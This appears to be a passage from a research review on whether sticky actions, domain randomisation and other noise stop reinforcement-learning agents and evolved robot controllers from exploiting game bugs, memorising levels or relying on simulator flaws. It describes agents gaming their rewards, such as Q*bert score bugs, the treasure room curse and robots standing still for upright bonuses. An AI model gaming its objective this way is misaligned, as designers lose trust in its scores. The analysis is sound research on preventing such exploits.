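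Researchers now commonly treat sticky actions as a safeguard against memorisation. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for example, states that they prevent an algorithm from memorising the correct sequence of actions. The Brute's results support this for sequences that cover a whole game, though neural networks can memorise in less obvious ways. The documentation makes the more limited claim that the noise helps to separate research on finding good sequences from research on robust control, and neither claim is about bugs.

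### From the Brute to a learning agent

The experiment shows that an algorithm that needs determinism fails without it. It doesn't show whether a learning agent would give up a particular bug, partly because the Brute couldn't switch to reacting to the screen when its stored sequences stopped working, so its score collapsed. A learning agent could turn to the intended strategy, but it could also find a version of the trick that needs less exact timing, or keep attempting the original because occasional successes outweigh the failures.

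The experiment also measured scores, not exploit rates. Machado and colleagues point out that agents in some games can maximise their score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards while ignoring what human players would consider the main goal. A learner that did this both with and without noise would look robust in their table. The Q\*bert results from their 60-game test also don't show whether noise prevented an exploit. After 200 million frames with sticky actions, DQN averaged 9,876 points and Sarsa 6,993, far below the nearly one million that the bug can yield, but Machado and colleagues don't show that the same learners would have found the bug without noise.

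A large drop in score doesn't prove that an agent was exploiting determinism either, because noise can also disrupt the way an agent learns. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested BYOL-Explore, an agent that explores by seeking out situations it predicts badly, on Montezuma's Revenge. When curiosity was its only reward, sticky actions stopped its progress through the game's rooms almost at once. BYOL-Hindsight, a version modified to handle randomness better, explored most of the rooms under the same noise. The first agent probably got stuck because random control errors are unpredictable, so they kept earning it curiosity rewards without leading it to new rooms.

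Noise can also interfere with the training data. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that its agent's mean score across 57 games fell slightly with sticky actions. Part of the agent learned by predicting which action had been taken between two screens. With sticky actions, the game sometimes executed a different action from the one recorded, and the researchers blame these wrong labels for the fall. They say the agent still succeeds because it doesn't exploit determinism. The result suggests that the agent can do without determinism, but it could still be exploiting bugs that work when an input is a frame late.

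*Go-Explore* (2019) came close to testing a bug directly. Its algorithm first searches a noise-free game and stores the sequence of inputs that leads to each place it reaches. It completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 57 of 100 searches, and in 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring sequence used a bug called the "treasure room curse". A specific series of actions keeps the character in the treasure room indefinitely instead of moving it on to the next level, and gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing there.

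In a second phase, a neural network learns to match or beat the stored sequences while the game adds idle starts and sticky actions. Before this phase, the researchers discarded the sequences that used the bug so that it wouldn't inflate the scores. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* handles the same bug by discarding any test run that collects 30 or more rewards of exactly 1,000 points in a row. In both cases, the researchers excluded the exploit themselves instead of relying on noise to remove it.

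The sequences that *Go-Explore* kept also came from a search without noise. When the researchers trained on 10 of them at a time, all five attempts succeeded, and the resulting networks completed the first level in 99.8 percent of noisy test games. A memorised list of inputs can therefore be turned into a strategy that works under sticky actions. Repeating the second phase with the bug sequences left in would show whether the same is true of the treasure room curse.

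## Exploits relearned in a form that survives noise

The Brute could only replay stored actions, but an agent that learns to respond to the screen can adapt. When noise disrupts an exploit the agent used to perform from memory, further training can teach it to detect its errors and recover from them, so that the exploit works again. Few experiments have tracked an agent's use of a real bug during training with noise, and much of the evidence comes from similar behaviour, such as memorising levels.

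### How a brittle trick becomes a tolerant one

In a hypothetical platform game, a character can climb a wall that should be too smooth to climb. The wall has 20 seams between its tiles, and pressing "jump" on one exact frame at each seam lifts the character to the next. An agent has memorized the 20 presses. The designers then turn on sticky actions with a stickiness of 0.25 and continue training.

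At first the agent fails, because late presses leave it in positions it has rarely seen. From some of them it happens to press "jump" again at the right moment and still reaches the top. Training then makes that response more likely. Over many episodes the agent learns a closed-loop version of the trick, in which it chooses each action based on its current height and position, regardless of how it got there.

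Noise also favours some versions of the trick over others. If the seams on the left of the wall accept a press within three frames, climbs there succeed more often, so training reinforces them more. If the agent can walk back to the wall after a fall, it can also make up for a low success rate by trying again.

Correcting errors can save an enormous number of attempts. Let p = 1 − s be the chance that a press takes effect on the right frame, and let k be the number of presses. If every miss drops the character to the ground, the agent needs on average

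(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p) · pᵏ)

presses to reach the top. If a miss only leaves the character at the same seam, the agent needs k/p. With 20 presses and p = 0.75, the averages are about 1,260 and 27.

This only helps if the agent can detect an error in time to correct it. If an exploit depends on a single one-frame input and missing it kills the agent, the agent has no chance to recover.

### Memorised mazes

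*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tested whether noise stops agents from memorising. The agents moved around small mazes containing five objects. Two added 1 point each, two subtracted 1 point each, and a key added 0.1 and ended the episode. An agent lost 1 point if it hadn't taken the key within 200 steps, and 0.01 each time it hit a wall. The best possible score was 2.1. The simplest mazes were empty 9-by-9 rooms. Two harder sets had 13-by-13 rooms with scattered blocks or winding corridors.

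The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 fixed levels and tested them on unseen levels. To force memorisation, they also flipped the sign of each object's value in the training levels with a set probability, and kept the same flips whenever a level repeated. The test levels had no flips. At a flip probability of 50 percent, an object's appearance doesn't predict its value in training, so an agent can score well there only by remembering each level.

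The table gives scores in the empty rooms without injected noise. The first number in each cell is for the training levels and the second is for new levels. Each score is an average over the three best of 20 training runs.

| Training levels | No flips | 20% flipped | 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
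| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

The agents could memorise 1,000 random levels almost perfectly, but 10,000 were too many for the network.

The researchers then repeated the training with a stickiness of 0.25, with random starting positions, and with both. In the empty rooms, the agents still fitted even random training levels almost optimally, except for the largest set, which they had not fitted well without noise either. In the rooms with blocks, combining the two kinds of noise made large sets of random levels harder to memorise. In the corridors, the combination did not significantly change the training scores. Noise improved the scores on new levels, but they remained well below the training scores.

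Noise added only at evaluation mostly failed to reveal which agents had memorised their training levels. Agents trained without noise kept high scores on those levels under sticky actions, random starts or both, even when they did badly on new levels. Random starts did reveal memorisation in one agent, which had trained on 10 corridor levels. When it started in an unfamiliar part of a familiar maze, it stayed stuck in a corner until time ran out. In the same maze with sticky actions, it collected everything of value and lost only a few hundredths of a point in collisions.

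Another agent, trained on 1,000 random levels, also coped with random starts. It had seen so many mazes that it had learned to find its way around them. This general skill made its memorised knowledge more robust, because the agent could start anywhere and still use its memory of which objects were valuable.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that sticky actions did so little harm because their agents, which chose actions partly at random during training, had probably already met the states that a sticky action leads to. An agent can thus learn to correct errors before anyone injects noise. In a maze, an agent can also usually undo a wrong step with just one more. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about tricks that depend on one exact frame.

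The noise was also mild, even at a stickiness of 0.99. In the main version of the experiment, the environment repeated the action the agent had last requested, not the last one executed, so a command could never be more than one step late. A stickiness of 0.99 therefore amounted to little more than a constant one-step delay, and the agents' scores fell only slightly. When the researchers repeated the last executed action instead, high stickiness made every agent fail, because the environment kept executing the initial "stay". Competent agents failed along with the memorisers, so neither version of the experiment could be used to distinguish them.

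Memorisation is only a stand-in for exploitation here. The mazes had no bug, and the agents collected objects as the rules allowed. But like agents that exploit a bug, they scored well in training without gaining the ability the designers wanted, which was to solve mazes in general. With half the values flipped, there was also no general strategy for them to learn instead. The experiment therefore shows that noise didn't stop the agents from learning an unwanted strategy, but not that they would have preferred it to an intended one.

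In the 20 percent column, the agents had something closer to a real choice between learning a general rule and learning the exceptions. An object's usual value was still right four times out of five, so a general rule would have worked fairly well. But the agents trained on 1,000 such levels scored 2.0 out of 2.1, which means they had learned most of the exceptions. On new levels they scored 1.1, compared with 2.0 for agents trained without flips.

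### A bug that works eight times in thirty

In *Back to Basics*, an agent learned to exploit a bug in Q\*bert even though each game began with a random wait. The exploit worked in only about 8 of 30 test games, or 27 percent, but each success brought close to a million points. With scores that high, a success rate of 1.7 percent would have been enough to match the next best training run, even if every failed game had scored nothing.

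Thirty games give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to 44 percent. Since only the initial wait varied, the rate is the share of possible waits that lead to the bug, perhaps 4 to 13 out of 30. The rate also describes only one network. The two other training runs with the same settings scored far too low to have used the bug.

The training method suited an exploit that scored very high but worked only some of the time. An evolution strategy improves a network by making many slightly altered copies and combining the best of them. Here, each of the 798 copies in a round played one game, and the algorithm took a weighted average of the 50 with the highest scores. If every copy had triggered the bug 27 percent of the time, about 213 would have done so in each round and filled all 50 places. A success rate of just over 6 percent would have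 been enough. When each copy is scored on a single game, a lucky strategy can score as well as a reliable one, so training may keep an exploit that noise has made unreliable.

The algorithm makes the altered copies by adding random numbers to the network's weights, which is a form of noise. But this noise didn't make the resulting policies robust in the game. *Back to Basics* reports that even the best networks for some games did much worse from different starting conditions. In Breakout, for example, the best training run averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158.

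The same algorithm found a second exploit in Q\*bert. The agent waits until an enemy is next to it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows, and the agent scores points for the kill. Because of a known bug, the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life, so the agent can repeat the trick indefinitely. The published version of *Back to Basics* gives this account, which corrects the explanation in the preprint that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points to gain another.

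The two exploits would probably respond differently to noisy controls. The blinking-platform exploit depends on a particular sequence of actions, whereas the second depends on an enemy the agent can see beside it. A slightly late jump may still work while the enemy is close, and the agent can set up another. However, the researchers didn't test either exploit with sticky actions. The second may also need more precision than it seems to, because a badly timed jump without the enemy might cost a life.

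### The reappearing key

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent surprised its makers by using a key that wasn't supposed to be there. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained the agent using one recorded human game worth 71,500 points. They started it near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20 percent of its attempts matched the recorded score for the rest of the game, they moved the starting point a little earlier, until the agent could play from the beginning.

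This backward training makes long, exact sequences much easier to learn. Salimans and Chen illustrate it with a toy task of N steps, in which one of the two actions at each step sends the agent back to the start. Random trial and error takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps to find the reward, while backward training takes about N². With N = 20, that is roughly a million steps compared with 400. Noise may protect a game partly by making long exploits hard to discover, but this protection is weaker when the agent can start from a recording.

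OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) explains that the randomness in the agent's own actions makes it very unlikely to reproduce a recorded sequence exactly, so it must learn to handle similar states. The agent therefore had some practice correcting errors before it faced injected noise.

The trained agent scored 74,500 points, partly by collecting more diamonds than the human player had. It also fetched a key that had reappeared, which the recording didn't include. The notes to the project's code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, describe the key's return as a flaw in the emulator that the agent learned to exploit, but Salimans and Chen describe it as a feature of the game that they hadn't known about, in which the key returns after enough time. If they are right, fetching it may not be an exploit.

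The researchers then tested the trained agent with three kinds of noise. With up to 30 idle frames at the start, most games still reached at least the recorded score. With a stickiness of 0.25, the average fell to 10,000 points, and with a 1 percent chance of a random action, it fell to 8,400. If the agent acts every four frames, a 12-minute game contains 10,800 decisions, so a 1 percent chance would make about 108 of them random. Anecdotal evidence suggests that such disturbances also lowered human players' scores, but by less.

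None of these accounts reports whether the agent still used the reappearing key under noise, and the scores don't show it either. In the noise-free game, the agent used the key almost nine minutes into about twelve minutes of play. An agent that averages 10,000 points probably rarely gets that far, so it may never have had the chance to use the key. The researchers also added the noise only after training, when the agent could no longer relearn anything.

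### Retraining found sequences under noise

*Go-Explore* uses the same backward method in its second phase, but with the noise already on while the agent learns from the stored sequences. The noise puts the agent in situations the stored sequence never covered. The agent has to match the sequence's score but gets no reward for copying its moves. It also has a reason to drop detours, because earlier rewards count for more, and the researchers saw it drop them.

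In Montezuma's Revenge, only 40 percent of attempts to retrain on a single stored sequence succeeded, so the researchers trained on ten at a time. The resulting networks averaged 43,763 points under noise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 36,718 to 50,196. When the researchers gave the search extra information, such as the character's position and which keys it held, the networks averaged 666,474. One later scored over 18 million with the usual time limit removed, compared with a human world record of about 1.2 million. Retraining without the extra information took an average of 4.35 billion frames, compared with 1.2 billion for each search.

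*First return, then explore* applied an improved version of Go-Explore to 11 games. After retraining with sticky actions, the agent had a higher average score than the noise-free search in seven games, the same score in one and a lower score in three. The average rose from 613,815 to 1,422,628 in Centipede and fell from 13,385 to 7,588 in Gravitar. The comparison slightly favors the retrained networks, because each could learn from the best of ten searches. Still, a strategy that began as a fixed list of inputs usually scored at least as well after the agent learned to carry it out under noise.

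No documented game bug went through this process. The researchers had removed the obvious candidate, the treasure room curse, from the stored sequences beforehand. The agents could in principle have rediscovered it during retraining. Their scores offer a rough check, because an agent that stayed in the treasure room would have gained points without completing levels, raising its points per level. The stored sequences for the version with extra information completed three levels and scored between 35,200 and 51,900 points, or about 12,000 to 17,000 per level. The retrained networks averaged 49.7 levels at about 13,400 points each, and the 18-million-point run completed 1,441 levels at about 12,500 each. Both figures are within the range of the stored sequences, so they show no sign of the bug.

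This doesn't mean that noise removed the curse, since the agents had no example of it to learn from. They did have a set of memorised routes to learn from, and here the noise turned reliance on determinism into competent play, as its advocates want.

The agent couldn't relearn some sequences. In Pitfall, the search with extra information found routes worth about 70,000 points, but retraining on the full routes failed. The researchers suspect that the agent couldn't tell apart places that looked alike on the screen but required different actions. Retraining on shorter routes, worth about 36,000 points, worked, and the retrained networks averaged 59,494 points.

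A route can also be too dangerous to repeat under noise. *Go-Explore* describes an agent that has to cross a busy highway. In a noise-free simulation, the search can find a precisely timed path between the cars that is shorter than a detour over a bridge. If the researchers keep only the shortest routes, the agent will have to learn a crossing that no policy can make reliably once the traffic varies.

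Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, made a similar objection in a blog post when the first results appeared. In his example, an archer can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wider one worth 50. A strong wind makes the wider target the better choice, and an agent that trains in the wind from the start can learn to aim for it. An agent that has to match a recording of perfect shots at the tiny bullseye may find that impossible in the wind. Starting from a stored exploit can help an agent make the exploit robust, but it can also tie the agent to a version that can't be made robust.

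### Shortcuts in altered Atari games

An agent may also depend on a regularity that control jitter doesn't disturb. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height by watching the opponent. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested for this shortcut in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by rewriting values in the game's memory so that the opponent's paddle stayed still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. This made the game no harder, but an agent that relied on the opponent's paddle could no longer use it to judge the ball's height.

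The researchers built more than 200 such alterations and tested several kinds of agent on about 30 of them, across 17 games. Many made the game easier, for example by stopping all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, or by removing the enemies in Kangaroo. Every type of agent did worse overall. Even IMPALA, which kept an average score above that of human experts, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also gave to people. About 130 people each played one game and then its altered version. They did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the alteration changed the maze.

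According to Delfosse and colleagues, all the agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, at a stickiness of 0.25. The researchers trained only some of the agents themselves and took most of the others from collections published by the agents' developers. At least in Pong, the noise didn't remove the shortcut because watching the opponent's paddle was still as useful as before. Sticky actions sometimes delay the agent's paddle, but the opponent's paddle still follows the ball.

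These shortcuts are not exploits in the full sense, because an agent that wins at Pong by watching its opponent is still doing what the designers wanted. A drop in score on an altered game doesn't prove that the agent used a shortcut, because the alteration can produce screens that the agent has never seen. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels barely reacted to changes of colour, which suggests that unfamiliar images explain part of the drop, though most of these agents still did much worse when the rules of movement changed. The study compares types of agent rather than levels of stickiness, so it can't show whether the noise made shortcuts less common.

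## Noise that stays the same and noise that varies between episodes

An agent can learn to rely on noise that stays the same, such as sticky actions with a fixed probability of repeating the last action, just as the Brute relied on the absence of noise. Researchers who evolved robot controllers in simulation in the 1990s saw both kinds of dependence. One of them, Nick Jakobi, then argued that designers should randomize the unrealistic parts of a simulation before every episode, so that no successful agent could depend on them.

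### Three noise levels on a small robot

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested how much noise a simulation needs for its controllers to work on a real robot. Their robot, the Khepera, is a cylinder 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors, which detect nearby objects and can also measure light. The researchers measured how its sensors and motors behaved, including their random variation, and built a simulation from the results.

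They then used an evolutionary algorithm to find small neural networks to serve as controllers. The algorithm repeatedly bred new networks from high-scoring ones, with random changes. In one task, the robot had to drive fast around a cluttered arena without crashing, and it lost points if its left and right turns didn't balance. In the other, it had to approach a desk lamp, and it scored more the closer it stayed. Each score came from two trials, or episodes, of 20 simulated seconds.

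For each task, the researchers ran the algorithm five times at each of three noise levels: none, the level they had measured on the real robot, and double that. They loaded the resulting controllers onto the Khepera and gave each one a mark out of ten for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and another for how closely the real robot matched the simulated one. The table gives the average marks.

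| Noise in simulation | Obstacle avoidance: quality | Obstacle avoidance: match | Light seeking: quality | Light seeking: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Realistic | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best average in every column. But the marks were subjective, because the researchers judged the behaviour themselves and saw no clear way to score it objectively, and each average covers only five controllers. The differences in match between realistic noise and the other levels are about 1.6 to 2.1 standard errors, which is suggestive at best.

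### A perfect right angle and a noisy threshold

One controller that evolved without noise circled the room by making turns of exactly 90 degrees. In the simulation, the same situation always produced the same turn, so the robot could repeat its circuit forever and score well. The real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice, so it couldn't repeat the circuit. If each turn is off by about 3 degrees at random, the robot's heading is typically off by 15 degrees after 25 turns. The network was also blind on one side, so the real robot hit objects.

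A light-seeking controller that evolved with double noise had the opposite problem. It used a light sensor on each side to drive the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received a little light, but not enough to push both readings over the network's threshold at once, so with little noise the robot would jitter on the spot. With double noise, random errors occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold together, and the robot moved forward.

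This controller used the noise to perform close to optimally in simulation, where it earned 7 out of 10 for quality. On the real robot it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. It got 2 out of 10 for match, the lowest mark of all 30 controllers.

A rough calculation shows why doubling the noise matters so much here. Suppose the two readings sit two standard deviations of realistic noise below the threshold, their errors are independent and normally distributed, and the network reads them ten times a second. Both readings then cross the threshold together about once every three minutes with realistic noise, and about once every four seconds with double noise.

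### Jakobi's case for redrawing

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that the light-seeker could rely on the extra noise because it was there in every trial. To prevent this, designers first have to separate two kinds of feature in their simulation:

- Base-set aspects model the real interactions between robot and environment that the designers want the behaviour to depend on, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands.
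- Implementation aspects are the other features that a controller could come to depend on. They have no basis in reality, but the simulation needs them to be complete.

For example, designers may know that a sensor returns a value from 0 to 13 when it points in a certain direction, but not how the values are spread within that range. The range is a base-set aspect. If the simulation always returns 7, that choice is an implementation aspect. Replacing the 7 with a random number at every step doesn't solve the problem, because a controller could learn to rely on the value changing from step to step.

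Jakobi argues that a controller will work in reality if it depends only on base-set aspects and can tolerate errors in how the simulation models them. To meet the first condition, designers randomly vary every implementation aspect between trials, widely enough that the only practical way to score well consistently is to ignore it. To meet the second, they also vary the base-set aspects this way, but only by about as much as they expect the simulation to be wrong. Realistic sensor noise stays on throughout each trial, and its level should also vary slightly between trials.

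### A T-maze without a junction

Jakobi tested the method on a task that required memory. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor and passed a light on its left or right. When it reached the T-junction at the end, it had to turn towards the side where the light had been.

The simulation modelled only how the robot moved, how its infrared sensors responded to the walls of a straight corridor, and how its light sensors responded to a bright light. It contained no T-junction. Instead, after the simulated robot had travelled a set distance, the program rotated it by 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of a second corridor. There, it faced a wall with open space on either side, as it would at a real junction.

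But the simulation also had a wall behind the robot, where a real maze would have the corridor it had just left. Jakobi treated the sensor readings from that part of the wall as an implementation aspect, making them as high as possible in some trials, low in some, and random in others. A controller could therefore score reliably only by ignoring them.

Before each trial, the program also redrew

- the side of the light and the length of the lit section
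- the width of the corridors, from 13 to 23 cm
- the length of the first corridor, from 40 to 60 cm
- the robot's starting direction, within 22.5 degrees of straight ahead
- small errors in the wheel speeds, and the range over which the infrared sensors responded.

Each controller's score was its average over ten trials. In each trial it earned points for distance and a 100-point bonus for turning the right way. Jakobi loaded one evolved network onto a real Khepera robot and ran it 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. It succeeded every time, including in the narrowest corridor, which was outside the range it had trained on. With no failures in 60 runs, its true failure rate in these conditions is unlikely to be above 5 percent.

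In a second test, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square while lamps overhead flashed at different frequencies. The simulation specified only that pixels showing a wall were darker than pixels showing a shape. Before each trial, the program chose whether the exact brightness would vary over time, vary as the robot turned, or stay constant. Some trials therefore lacked this noise, so a controller couldn't rely on it. The real robot succeeded in 195 of 200 runs. Controllers that earlier researchers had evolved on the real robot were about 80 percent reliable in suitable lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

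These results show that controllers can learn not to rely on the false parts of a simulation. It's unclear how much of the success came from redrawing, because Jakobi didn't evolve controllers for either task with the same simulation held fixed. The earlier triangle-seeking controllers also used a different kind of network.

### When an unreliable exploit still pays

The method works only if a reliable strategy scores more on average than an unreliable one. This holds in the T-maze, where no trial scores much more than a proper run through the maze. A controller that depended on something true in only half of the trials would miss many of the bonuses. *Running Across the Reality Gap* (Jakobi, 1998) explicitly requires that the scoring give full marks only to controllers that reliably perform the behaviour.

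Exploits in games often yield far higher returns than proper play. If an exploit yields R times the return of proper play in a fraction q of the variants and nothing in the rest, it still has a higher average return than proper play whenever qR is greater than 1.

Robot designers now use the same idea, which they call domain randomisation, when they randomly vary features of the simulated world during training. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training then maximises the average return over the whole range of environments. An exploit that yields a very high return in a few environments can therefore outweigh ordinary performance in all the others.

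An agent can do even better if it can find out which variant it is in. Suppose that a wall in a simulated warehouse is solid in nine episodes out of ten and has a gap in the tenth. A robot can touch the wall first, drive through if there is a gap, and otherwise take the intended route. If the test costs c, its average payoff is

qR + (1 − q) − c

With q = 0.1 and R = 2, a robot that always tries the wall averages only 0.2, but one that tests it first averages 1.1 − c. The robot gains from the exploit if c, the return it loses by testing, is less than a tenth of the intended return. The test is useful because the gap stays open or closed for the whole episode. If the gap instead opened and closed at random at every step, the robot would learn little about the next step by touching the wall.

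Some robot designers train agents to do this kind of inference on purpose. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a review of the differences between simulation and reality, describes rapid motor adaptation, in which a network infers the current physics and the policy adjusts to it. But policies don't learn this skill automatically. In the real-robot tests in *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020), policies that could remember their recent observations and actions usually did worse than simpler ones. The researchers suspect that the episodes were too short for the policies to identify the physics.

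### Errors that nobody thought to vary

Designers can vary a feature between episodes only if they know it exists. Jakobi describes identifying such features as the hardest part of making the implementation aspects unreliable, because many of them are accidental by-products of building a simulation. An undiscovered bug in a game is also an accidental by-product.

Robotics researchers have at least catalogued the common errors. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can perform very well in simulation by abusing inaccuracies and odd special cases. Their review includes these sources of error:

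- Simulators simplify contact, for example by treating touching surfaces as a few points or as springs, which can create forces that don't exist in reality.
- They calculate motion in discrete time steps, so small errors build up over a long task.
- They often replace detailed shapes with simpler ones when checking for collisions, and check only at each time step.
- Most treat motors as if they responded instantly and in exact proportion to the command.
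- Many add sensor noise from a simple bell curve with a fixed width, although real noise depends on motion, temperature and light.

A policy can overfit to that last simplification and then fail when it meets real noise, much as the light-seeking Khepera did.

Varying the wrong feature may not remove an exploit. Suppose a simulated robot throws a ball at 10 metres per second and the simulator checks for collisions 100 times a second. The ball moves 10 cm between checks, so it can pass through a wall 5 cm thick. Varying the ball's mass between episodes wouldn't stop this if the robot could still throw it at the same speed, but varying the thickness of the wall or the length of the time step might.

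Aljalbout and colleagues credit domain randomisation with helping against every type of mismatch they cover. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, identify a limit. They take a robot's equations of motion and move every effect of the redrawn parameters to one side:

original motion terms = motor torque + τ(s, p)

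Here s is the state and p is the set of redrawn parameters, such as mass and friction. Randomising the physics has the same effect as adding an extra torque, τ, to the robot's joints. The simulator's formulas determine the form of that torque. If the formulas leave out an effect, such as the way friction in a real gear depends on its recent movement, no choice of parameters can produce it.

Cha and colleagues replace the redrawn parameters with a small neural network that converts the robot's state into extra joint torques. The network gets new random weights at the start of each episode, so the simulated physics is wrong in a different way each time. The extra torques aren't meant to match any particular error in the simulator.

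Cha and colleagues report that, in simulation, policies trained this way succeeded in 99.7 percent of trials with the standard range of physics and 98.4 percent with a wider range. An earlier method based on random forces achieved 82.3 and 77.9 percent. The researchers also tested policies on a real humanoid robot walking across a soft gym mat. The robot fell with every policy trained by ordinary domain randomisation but crossed the mat with every policy trained by the new method.

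This lets designers cover more exploitable errors without specifying them. Random torques might break a gait that depends on an unrealistic contact force. They wouldn't stop a robot from walking through a gap in a wall, which it can do under almost any physics.

### Features that every variant shares

Jakobi points out that redrawing the noise also fails if all the variants share a feature the agent can exploit. In the simulated hide-and-seek that Dharna and colleagues describe, varying the weight of the boxes would have changed how fast the seekers could surf on them, but the rule that made surfing possible would have been the same in every episode.

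A flawed scoring rule often stays the same across episodes. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, evolved controllers for simulated walking robots. One of their scoring systems gave most of the robots one point per step for staying upright, in addition to rewarding progress. Many of these robots stood still in a stable posture, which scored about 1,000 points in a 1,000-step episode. The program randomized the starting posture before every episode, but the bonus was always available.

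More variation between episodes seems to have encouraged this exploit. When the researchers cut the variance of the starting posture from 0.1 to 0.03, some of the four-legged and "half-cheetah" robots learned to walk. This is probably because varied starting postures made walking harder to learn, while standing still earned points fairly reliably.

Steady noise had the opposite effect. Carvalho and Nolfi added random errors to the robots' actions at every step, with a variance of either 0.01 or 0.3. Robots that evolved with the larger errors were less likely to get stuck standing still, and they scored better even when tested with the smaller errors. This is one of the few results in which noise during training made an exploit less common even when almost all the noise was removed.

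The researchers think the noise made selection less predictable, which helped the algorithm escape standing still, a strategy that scored better than similar ones but less than walking could. If they are right, noise would not have the same benefit when the exploit is the highest-scoring strategy.

They also tried action noise that grew during each episode or from one generation to the next, and found no advantage over constant noise. This isn't quite a test of Jakobi's proposal, because the noise grew on a fixed schedule instead of changing at random between episodes.

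Success on a real robot doesn't rule out exploits of this kind. A controller that depends on false physics will probably fail there, but one that collects points for standing still can do the same on the real robot.

### Too much variation

If designers vary everything widely to cover every possible error, the agent may learn nothing. Jakobi met this problem in the triangle task. Evolution in the randomised simulation repeatedly failed to produce a reliable controller with the kind of network used in earlier experiments, and succeeded only after Jakobi changed the type of network and other parts of the algorithm.

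Carvalho and Nolfi measured how variation hides differences in skill. They scored the same group of controllers twice and calculated how far each one moved in the ranking, as a share of the largest possible move. If the scores were pure luck, the average move, V, would be about one third. The remaining signal is therefore

signal = (1/3 − V) / (1/3)

With a variance of 0.1 in the starting posture and a scoring system better suited to evolution, the signal was 25 percent for a one-legged hopping robot and 3 percent for a humanoid. The hopper learned to move well, but the humanoid didn't learn to walk. When the variance was reduced to 0.03, the humanoid learned to walk in most runs.

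Averaging over more episodes gives a more accurate score, and Jakobi's method depends on testing each controller in several trials. But more episodes don't always produce better controllers. Carvalho and Nolfi scored controllers on between one and ten episodes, ignoring the extra computing time. More episodes improved the results for three of the five robots, made no clear difference for one and made the two-legged "walker" worse. Carvalho and Nolfi suggest that averaging may favour mediocre but dependable strategies. That would help remove an unreliable exploit, but it could also remove skilled behaviour that takes time to become reliable.

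Varying the physics over even a modest range can help. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a simulated quadrotor that had to balance a pendulum. During training, the program rescaled the quadrotor's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10 percent every ten episodes. In tests with varied physics, the policy trained this way averaged a reward of 643, compared with 440 for a policy trained with fixed physics. It was therefore more tolerant of physical changes, but we can't tell from the reward whether either policy used an exploit.

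### Random forces against redrawn physics

The most direct comparison of steady noise with between-episode variation on a real robot only partly supports Jakobi's argument. Valassakis and colleagues trained policies for a robot arm in simulation and tested them on the real arm without further training. The arm had to reach a point above a table, push a block to a target, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a target.

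One version of the training redrew between 56 and 67 features for reaching and pushing, including masses, friction and control settings, at the start of each episode. Another kept the physics constant and applied random forces, drawn anew at every step from a fixed range. A third used neither. The table compares policies without memory. Each cell gives the success rate in simulation, followed by the rate on the real arm.

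| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 100% / 19% | 100% / 19% | 100% / 0% |
| Redrawn physics | 99% / 62% | 55% / 33% | 40% / 0% |
| Random forces | 100% / 86% | 100% / 81% | 78% / 14% |

Random forces gave the highest real success rate in all three tasks, although the 14 percent for sliding is a single success in seven attempts. However, the object fell off the plate in 57 percent of real attempts with the policy trained on random forces, and never with the one trained on redrawn physics. Valassakis and colleagues found no strong overall winner in the full results, which include the returns.

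This result is surprising if an agent can always exploit steady noise, but the researchers had adjusted the random forces until simulated movements varied about as much as real ones. The disturbance on the real arm was therefore likely to be about as large as in training. The light-seeking Khepera, by contrast, had relied on noise that disappeared. Redrawn physics may also have been too hard to learn from, since the pushing policy succeeded only 55 percent of the time in its own simulation. Random forces had far fewer settings and took hours to tune instead of days.

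The comparison measured success at the intended task, not exploit rates. Without randomisation, the policies' success at reaching fell from 100 percent in simulation to 19 percent on the real arm. The policies may have exploited errors in the simulator, or they may never have learned to correct their movements.

Designers can also combine both kinds of noise. *HiLo* (2025) trains a humanoid with random forces that are redrawn at every step and a motor offset that stays the same for a whole episode. The policy has to handle both sudden disturbances and a body that differs slightly from one episode to the next.

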